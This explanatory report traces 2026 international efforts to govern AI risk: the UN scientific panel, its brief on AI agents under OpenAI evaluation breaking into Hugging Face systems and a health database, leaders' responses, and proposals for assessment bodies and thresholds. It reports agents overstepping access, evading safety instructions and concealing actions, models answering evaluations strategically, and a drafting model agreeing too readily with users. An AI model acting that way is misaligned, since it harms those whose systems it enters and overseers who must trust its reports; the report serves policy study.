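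The evidence on jobs conflicts. One American study found a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Differences in method could also explain some of the gap.

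The members call their central problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Annual reports add to the delay, as Bengio's other team had already found. The panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it could grow by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months before the next annual report. The thematic briefs are meant to fill the gap between annual reports.

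The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. The members took this to exclude autonomous weapons, and malicious uses of chemistry and biology to the extent that these concern the military. The panel therefore cannot give a complete account of how dangerous AI could become. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference chose to leave weapons out themselves, whereas governments made the exclusion a condition of the panel's mandate.

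It also depends on donations. The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for money and other help. Uncertain funding was one weakness of the Global Partnership on AI.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the preliminary report as its scientific starting point. Every government could take part on equal terms, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also attended. The co-chairs came from Estonia and El Salvador. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

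Over the preceding six months, organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Those who wrote in may not be typical, but the difference helps explain later disputes. A government with no AI industry may worry more about being cut off from the technology than about losing control of it.

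### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and released it on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief took about two months, a third of the time the IPCC needs for a technical paper.

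The panel distinguished what the incident established from what might happen with more capable agents. According to the UN announcement, the incident established that a misaligned goal, the capability to act on it and a permissive environment can occur together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Drawing also on wider research, it raised a more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

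The rest is extrapolation. The same mechanisms might cause more serious harm in more capable agents, and a local failure might spread across organisations and borders. Today's safeguards might also stop working once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

The judgement depends partly on how loss of control is defined. The panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio's other team, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The incident would not meet the second definition, because people stopped it, but it comes much closer to the first. A minister who reads both documents could easily conclude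 that the experts had changed their minds, although the difference is partly one of definition.

The incident is better evidence than the provoked behaviour in earlier laboratory experiments, but it happened at one company during an evaluation, so it cannot show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. Bengio argued that it was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals and considered it a reason to question how companies train agents.

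### Against apocalyptic language

Three panel members criticised the way some people in the industry talk about AI risk on the day the brief came out. Earlier that month, a former Anthropic employee had said that developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Asked about such remarks, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that scientists should invest in working out what they know and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa said that people had long talked as if AI risk meant either killer robots or nothing worth worrying about. Bengio wanted a rational discussion of both the severity of the risks and the uncertainty about them, and said that shouting leads others to shout back.

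Barral's employer builds frontier models and would benefit from calmer coverage. That doesn't apply to Bengio, who has warned about catastrophic risks for years. He was objecting to certainty and did not mean to dismiss the danger. When the panel published its preliminary report in July, he said in a statement that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa said in the same statement that the risks "to our species" were too high.

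The UN's other messages were less restrained. Guterres had just named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality as three existential threats. The announcement of the brief included the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

### What leaders asked for in September

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) found that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that month, up from five speeches four years earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face was a focusing event, but it cannot explain why the panel exists, since governments had agreed to create the panel a year before. The asteroid over Chelyabinsk likewise drew attention to an institution that had already been designed.

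The incident did affect what leaders asked for next. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

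- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

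The third request would go well beyond the panel's mandate and come close to what the UN's advisers deferred in 2024. It is also the most cautiously worded. A government can explore creating an institution for years without founding one, so the signatories have committed themselves to little.

Such thresholds would be harder to agree on than those for asteroids, because AI companies run most of the tests themselves. An institution that convened states when a threshold was reached would first need a common test and access to the models.

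Unlike the UN panel, the scientific panel of independent experts under the European Union's AI Act can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information from the company and evaluate the model.

Guterres asked governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, rather than proposing a specific institution (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to have its own models and the capacity to audit others'. Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its panel. President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist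 scheme" for controlling AI.

### The Security Council

On 23 September France, as president of the Security Council, convened ministers to discuss frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the council's responsibility for international security. The same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also gained access to a government database of health statistics.

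Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States opposed shifting responsibility to international organisations. China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

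Each position suits its government's place in the competition. Trump claims that the United States leads China by at least a year, and the leader would lose the most from international limits. A country that is behind has more to gain from shared technology and from restraint by its rival. That does not make either argument wrong. The United States can reasonably doubt that a body of 193 states could write sensible rules for technology that most of them do not build, or that every government would obey them. China can reasonably object to a few companies and one government deciding alone how much risk everyone else must bear. The Security Council cannot impose rules on either country because both have a veto.

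In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Developing countries that want access to models and training could find such a body more attractive than one that mainly restricts AI. As founder and host, China would have considerable influence over the agenda.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after the council met, the United States and China ended a summit in Washington with their own AI arrangement. According to the White House's published terms, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks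 "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

Neither government accepted any limit on what it may build. Trump said afterwards the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and he did not want to open American work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Xi Jinping said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

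The channel could still be useful. AI agents from one country might get into sensitive infrastructure in the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would then convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because they too feared that a misunderstanding could start a war.

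Such a channel can work only if both sides know when to use it. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either government should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. But by mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The published terms also don't define "incident". Even the numerical thresholds for asteroids did not automatically trigger mission planning in 2025.

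Because the arrangement gives no third country a say, it is compatible with the American rejection of global governance, but it also does little for other states whose systems an incident might harm.

### The divided vote in November

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes all UN members, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The vote was 79 to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47.

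| Question in 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the panel, February | Against | In favour |
| The call by 22 leaders, September | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Security Council meeting, September | Rejected global governance | Wanted limits and cooperation |
| Channel for incidents, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Russian draft, November | Against | In favour |

Russia presented the draft as a defence of countries that want to build a digital future without a few states and corporations dictating it. The text affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few companies or states. Brazil, India and China voted for it. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules. The panel's figures on the concentration of computing power support the developing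 countries' complaint.

The opponents mostly objected to the text and how it was produced. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as tricks to postpone important decisions.

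CNews reports that Western governments particularly disliked the draft's principles on open exchange of technology. The panel's evidence on this issue does not fully support either side. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, users can adapt it to local needs, keep sensitive data at home and continue using it whatever the developer later decides. But they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor misuse.

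Most of the European and Asian governments that opposed the draft had voted in February to appoint the panel's members, so their opposition was not a rejection of the panel. They were unwilling to let Russia and its co-sponsors define what supporting the panel means. Mexico voted for the draft but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. The vote gives some support to the American fear that authoritarian governments would try to steer UN work on AI, although a General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding.

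The full General Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish its first comprehensive report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the Dialogue.

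## Proposals for how claims about AI risk should reach governments

Governments created the UN scientific panel on AI without deciding how they would respond to its findings. Researchers had been designing such bodies since at least 2023, and some of their designs go much further than the panel. The designs differ on who should run an assessment, how many jobs one organisation should do, what should happen after an alarming finding, and which older institution to copy.

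### Who should run the assessment

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues proposed assessing AI risk on two tracks. The UN would lead a broad assessment open to all governments, which would be slow but widely accepted. A smaller group of independent scientists would continue the report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, concentrating on the risks of the most advanced systems, and could work faster and in more depth.

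Governments now have something close to this in the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. Bengio helps to lead both, which makes them easier to coordinate but less useful as checks on each other.

Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that nobody was getting scientists to agree on what the evidence means. He distinguished this from producing evidence and from synthesizing it, which he thought Bengio's report did well. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, take on the work of building consensus. He rejected the AI summits because they change with politics. In 2023 the American vice-president spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", and in 2025 her successor told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI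 safety.

Bommasani suggests three cheap trials: a year-round working group, a category of papers that reconcile conflicting evidence, and debates with researchers surveyed before and after. He would start with narrow technical questions, such as which tests of a model are valid and what they cost. He borrows two practices from the IPCC: reaching agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting, and stating the remaining uncertainty in standard terms.

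The main weakness of Bommasani's trials is that they don't involve governments. The IPCC prepared governments for climate talks partly by involving their officials. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for money, and many of its participants work for them. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest in much the same way as it does in peer review. But finding enough experts with no stake in how governments regulate the industry is harder than stopping someone from reviewing a colleague's paper.

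### One organisation or several

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, began with the jobs that need doing and proposed a separate body for each:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build expert agreement on opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance;
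- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to give poorer countries access to the technology;
- an AI Safety Project, to bring researchers together in a joint laboratory, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN.

Only the first exists in recognisable form. The network of national AI institutes works on common testing methods but cannot impose standards. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would do part of the third job.

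The best argument for keeping the jobs apart is that they conflict. The IAEA both promotes nuclear power and inspects it. An AI body that handed out access to models while assessing their dangers would have a reason to play the dangers down. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports a similar view from a workshop of 22 experts, that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Separation also has drawbacks. A joint safety laboratory would need the newest models, which belong to companies, and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

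### What a finding should set off

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would require audits for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The audits would cover the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee them and could halt development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

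A common approximation for the amount of computation is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Whether the rules would cover a model depends on which threshold for training computation governments choose. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is above the threshold of 10²¹ operations that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed, but below the campaign group PauseAI's threshold of 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ as the threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only an international laboratory could build models, and one or two add another above which nobody could.

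Computation is attractive as a trigger because chips are physical objects from a concentrated industry, so inspectors can count them. But it measures risk only indirectly, and developers can build more capable models with the same amount every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a model just under a fixed threshold would perform like one that had needed eight times as much computation when the threshold was set. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would be hard under a treaty whose members meet once a year.

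A threshold based on what a model can do would reflect the danger more directly. Companies already have such thresholds in their safety policies, but Jackson and colleagues point out that phrases like "meaningful uplift" describe a concern without setting an enforceable number. California's frontier AI law is more specific. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and developers have to estimate whether their model could contribute to one.

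One method that Jackson and colleagues describe breaks a harm such as a cyberattack into parts:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at an attack with five steps, each with a 40 per cent chance of working. About 1 per cent of attempts, or one a year, will succeed. If AI raises the chance at each step to 50 per cent, about 3 per cent will succeed, so a modest gain at each step triples the harm. Such estimates are fragile because they assume the steps are independent. Most current risk models make this assumption, but it is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others.

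Luca Righetti, also cited by Scholefield and colleagues, describes another limitation of tests for dangerous abilities. He argues that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He proposes first deciding what evidence would persuade officials to stop a project, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and then designing tests to provide it. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe. Where the burden of proof falls matters a great deal, because current tests are so poor that whoever bears it will often be unable to prove their case.

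### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Many of these designs borrow from nuclear control. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear control and found that the IAEA is often proposed as a model and often criticised as one. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is harder to track because it is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled the early nuclear programmes. Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

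Some of the studies therefore compare chips with uranium. Mauricio Baker concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying nuclear agreements if governments prepare the methods early and focus on hardware. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing, see limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation that detectors could find. Also, once somebody releases a trained model's weights, others can use the model without repeating the training, which has no close equivalent in the nuclear case.

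Hatz argues that a comparison with nuclear policy can be useful even where it breaks down, because it can show that a policy that succeeded there would fail for AI. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously debated international ownership of uranium mines. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to expect an "IAEA for AI" to work. The studies of domestic regulation are more optimistic. They recommend borrowing ordinary safety practices from nuclear power and aviation, such as reporting accidents and near misses, which require no agreement between rivals.

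### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

The calculation that showed how fast Bengio's yearly report ages works for any interval. If a capability doubles every d months, evidence that is t months old understates it by a factor of

2^(t ÷ d)

The most widely used measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon by how long a task takes a human expert. An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take the expert two hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days for models since 2023, and about every 197 days since 2019.

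| Source | Age of its evidence | Too low by a factor of (131 days) | Too low by a factor of (197 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief on a single event | 8 weeks | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Annual report, just before the next one | 1 year | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Six-year assessment, just before the next one | 6 years | About 110,000 | About 2,300 |

The table leaves out writing time. If evidence collection for an annual report ends three months before publication, the evidence is 15 months old when the next edition appears, and the factor at the faster rate is about 11. To keep the error below a factor of two, a body would have to publish new figures at least every four months, including drafting time.

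Nobody knows whether the trend will last six years, so the six-year figures are not forecasts, but they do show that the IPCC's timetable suits its subject. The best estimate of climate sensitivity has hardly changed since 1979, so a six-year-old report is still a good guide. Some findings about AI may also last, such as how a badly specified goal leads to unwanted behaviour, but numbers about current systems soon go out of date.

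Publishing faster helps only if the results are reliable. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and agents do worse on messier work. In May 2026, as the best models were becoming too capable for its test, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

Participants in the risk-modelling workshop did not agree on how often to update an assessment, but most thought that updates should be prompted by events as well as made on a regular schedule. The triggers they suggested were a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a key assumption. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in is an example of a response to such an event. A body that responds to events needs staff who can drop their other work, which is difficult with volunteers who meet a few times a year.

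### An experiment with AI-assisted assessment

AI might also speed up the writing. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, tested this on a disputed question in climate science, whether the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards could weaken or collapse. The team used Gemini models made by Google DeepMind, where some of them work. The 13 climate scientists who took part are also co-authors, and many had led work on IPCC reports.

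Over five weeks in late 2025, Gemini drafted an outline, the scientists revised it, and Gemini expanded it into a report with references from a collection of about 1,660 papers. Small groups then rewrote the sections, asking the system for changes or making their own, and a few members checked the whole text. The report went through 104 versions and ended at about 8,000 words. The software logged 46.5 hours of work, about 3.5 per scientist. Participants thought a similar job would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

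The team compared the first full draft with the final text sentence by sentence:

- share of the draft's sentences whose content survived = 123 ÷ 131 = 94%
- share of the final sentences with no counterpart in the draft = 168 ÷ 288 = 58%

The scientists kept nearly everything in the draft but still wrote most of the report. Their most important changes were to the draft's judgements. They contradicted its statement of full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and they lowered the confidence that people were the cause from medium to low. The draft had also missed evidence that the currents were more stable than previously thought. An official who read only the draft would have received a more certain and more worrying account than the scientists were prepared to give.

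The time saved is uncertain. There was no comparison group working without AI, the log didn't record work done outside the software, and the team switched to a newer Gemini model after the outline. The participants' estimates also conflict. Taking 46.5 hours instead of 100 to 200 means working about two to four times faster, but four of the 13 participants said the system had made them more than ten times faster. None of the participants trusted it fully, and eight had seen it agree too readily with its user.

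Even a large time saving would remove only part of the delay in a body like the IPCC, because outside review and government approval would still take time. An independent panel would gain more, but a panel on AI would be relying on a product of one of the companies it was assessing. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about using language models in place of human experts to estimate AI risk, and warn that more capable models may recognise such an exercise and answer strategically.

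### Evidence that companies hold

Drafting tools cannot help when assessors are not allowed to publish the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Outsiders could have seen little of this because the models responsible were unreleased.

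Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could say whether the removals mattered. They did matter, because Anthropic took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR said in a statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

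Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave two reasons for removing details from METR's work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): the details were commercially sensitive, and they could have shown other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. The second reason is serious, because publication might have worsened the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied to which passage. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

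Voluntary access had worked better before. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. Four companies let METR study the risks of their internal agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marks. Reviewers have also publicly disagreed with the companies they review. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that part of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and crude. But each company still decides, case by case, what outsiders may see and share.

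A legal right of access, like the audits in the conditional treaty, would stop companies from turning reviewers away. It would not by itself make the evidence public; IAEA inspectors, for example, keep most of what they learn confidential. A government could instead let two or three independent teams see the full evidence and compare their conclusions, much as three centres calculate the path of a threatening asteroid. The workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, with the main findings going to the public and the details to trusted technical bodies.

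For incident reporting, workshop participants took as their model NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gave people in aviation a neutral place to send information they hesitated to give their regulator. Participants also wanted legal protection for anyone who reports an AI hazard in good faith before a fix exists. In July 2026 METR set out what access outside investigators would need after an AI agent acts against people's intentions. These measures suit events like the Hugging Face break-in, but they would not have revealed the acceleration at Anthropic, where nothing had gone wrong. Governments therefore need access as well as reports.

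The same case shows how much control a company has when it sets its own thresholds. Anthropic wrote the threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, held most of the evidence and decided when to declare the threshold met. After reading the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had probably crossed it. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the progress it expected, not on what its current models had done.

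### Objections to a consensus body

Some researchers fear that seeking consensus will filter out unlikely disasters. Bommasani concedes that experts agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes and disagree most about extreme AI risks. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop added that governments with an interest in low estimates had put pressure on the IPCC, and they expected AI companies and their governments to apply similar pressure. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 20 per cent, the middle estimate is 0.1 per cent but the average is about 2 per cent. A statement that all ten will sign is likely to give a figure close to 0.1 per cent.

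The usual reply is to publish the disagreement. Jackson and colleagues recommend running several risk models built on different assumptions, reporting where the results diverge, and using cautious upper estimates to set thresholds. The same safeguard may help most even in models that give very different totals. Publishing the disagreement is a good answer for a body that controls its own text, as the UN panel does, but a weaker one where governments approve each line. Loss of control is also the kind of poorly understood danger that the IPCC has tended to play down.

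A second objection is that AI has no equivalent of climate physics. The warming effect of carbon dioxide follows from laws that physicists can test in a laboratory. The link between computation and AI ability is an observed pattern that could stop, and nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past ones, because there have been none. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before they built a consensus, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. Experts already largely accept, for example, that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by what it adds to existing risks. His reply supports agreement on methods, but it does not give ministers a probability of catastrophe, and a panel that offered one now would mostly be reporting its members' opinions.

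The remaining objection is that governments can use a panel as a reason to wait, as some officials hoped to do with UNSCEAR and the IPCC. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the related point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that if governments demand strong evidence before they regulate, companies that hold the evidence have a reason not to produce it. They therefore want the earliest rules to make companies document and disclose what they know. Governments can require this without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Bommasani admits that consensus forms slowly but thinks the alternative is policy made without scientists.

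A government can also limit the delay by deciding in advance how it will respond to particular findings, as states did when they wrote regular reviews into the Montreal Protocol. The conditional treaty applies this idea to AI. Its thresholds would have to be revised often and might still be wrong, but a government that wanted to wait would have to argue against a commitment it had already made.

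## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to binding limits on CFCs and regular reviews 13 years after the first paper warning about the chemicals. Most of the other warnings took longer to lead to binding limits, and several have never done so.

In the table below, the first claim is the earliest one to explain how the harm would occur, and the numbers in brackets are the years elapsed since that claim. "Binding limits" means the first treaty to restrict something specific, dated by its adoption. This excludes the framework conventions on ozone (1985) and climate (1992), so the climate entry is the Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions.

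| Warning | First claim | First official assessment | Standing international body | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1896 | 1977 (81) | 1988 (92) | 1997 (101) |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1946 (1) | 1957 (12) | 1968 (23) |
| Fallout from nuclear tests | 1945 | 1956 (11) | 1955 (10) | 1963 (18) |
| Loss of control of AI | 1965 | 2024 (59) | 2025 (60) | None |
| Genetic engineering | 1973 | 1975 (2) | None | 2000 (27), on trade |
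| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1976 (2) | 1977 (3) | 1987 (13) |
| Asteroid impacts | 1980 | 1992 (12) | 2014 (34) | None |
| Nuclear winter | 1982 | 1985 (3) | None | None |
| Mirror life | 2024 | By 2026 (2) | None | None |

Governments created the UN radiation committee, UNSCEAR, a year before American and British scientists published the first official reviews of fallout. For genetic engineering, they went from national rules to a trade treaty without creating a standing international body in between.

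### How the start date changes the intervals

| Warning | Early start | Years to standing body | Later start | Years to standing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1896, Arrhenius's calculation | 92 | 1957, Revelle and Suess on the oceans | 31 |
| AI | 1965, Good's paper | 60 | 2014, Bostrom's book | 11 |
| Fallout | 1945, first nuclear explosion | 10 | 1954, Bravo test | 1 |

AI took almost twice as long as asteroids to get a standing body if we count from 1965, but only a third as long if we count from 2014. The starting date for ozone is more certain. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* puts the first clear and credible warning about CFCs in 1974. Although it notes that some people may see earlier missed clues, nobody had measured the gases in the air before the 1970s, so an earlier start would add only a few years.

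There is a good reason to measure the climate response from 1957. Before then nobody could show that carbon dioxide was building up, so an interval from 1896 includes the time scientists needed to check the claim as well as the time governments took to respond. A 2014 start for AI is harder to defend, because Bostrom's book developed older arguments and brought them to more readers without adding any measurements. Counting from when a warning becomes well known tends to make the government response look quick.

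The time between the first official assessment and binding limits depends less on this choice. It was 7 years for fallout, 11 for ozone, 20 for climate, 22 for the spread of nuclear weapons and 25 for genetic engineering. These figures are still debatable. For example, counting from a 1965 report by President Johnson's science advisers that covered carbon dioxide would add 12 years for climate. At the same pace, a treaty limiting AI would arrive between 2031 and 2049, but that range is based only on warnings that did lead to limits.

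### Six explanations

Nine cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, and they are not independent. For example, Mostafa Tolba tried to repeat the ozone treaty for climate, and governments designing bodies for AI had the IPCC in mind. But a single clear counterexample can show that a factor is unnecessary or insufficient.

Scientific consensus explains the ozone agreement better than it explains the other cases. Negotiators failed to agree on controls for three years, then agreed within two years of an assessment that both sides accepted. But the nuclear plan of 1946 failed even though the UN's scientific committee, which included Soviet members, had found no technical obstacle to international control. Governments also create expert bodies without waiting for consensus. Experts were still arguing about the effects of low doses of radiation when UNSCEAR began work, and about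 the risk of losing control of AI when the UN set up its AI panel, and in both cases the disagreement was a reason to have a body.

A focusing event, the Bravo test of March 1954, explains UNSCEAR well. The General Assembly created the committee 21 months later. Climate is a counterexample, because the WMO called for an intergovernmental mechanism in 1987, before the hot summer of 1988. The asteroid network was also designed before the Chelyabinsk explosion, and the UN's AI panel before the break-in at Hugging Face. In most of these fields, alarming events are frequent enough that one will usually fall within a year or two of any decision, so closeness in time is weak evidence that the event caused the decision. Events seem to have more effect on what governments ask for once a body exists or is being set up.

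The superpowers accepted the test ban of 1963 partly because it let them go on testing underground. Low cost also makes states less likely to object, but it doesn't give them a reason to act. Asteroids are the cheapest problem in the table, and an international network still took 34 years. Cost is better at explaining which limits states accept. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol, which it expected to bring benefits far greater than the cost. It signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and fear of the cost was one of the main reasons.

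The IPCC was quick to set up because the WMO and UNEP could host it. Both already had members, staff and meeting schedules, and the panel first met 18 months after the WMO's congress took up the idea. Nuclear winter counts against this explanation, because the General Assembly and the scientific federation ICSU each sponsored a study of it and either could have continued the work, but neither did. Governments can also build a new organisation when they want one badly enough, as they did with the IAEA, although that took more than three years from Eisenhower's speech.

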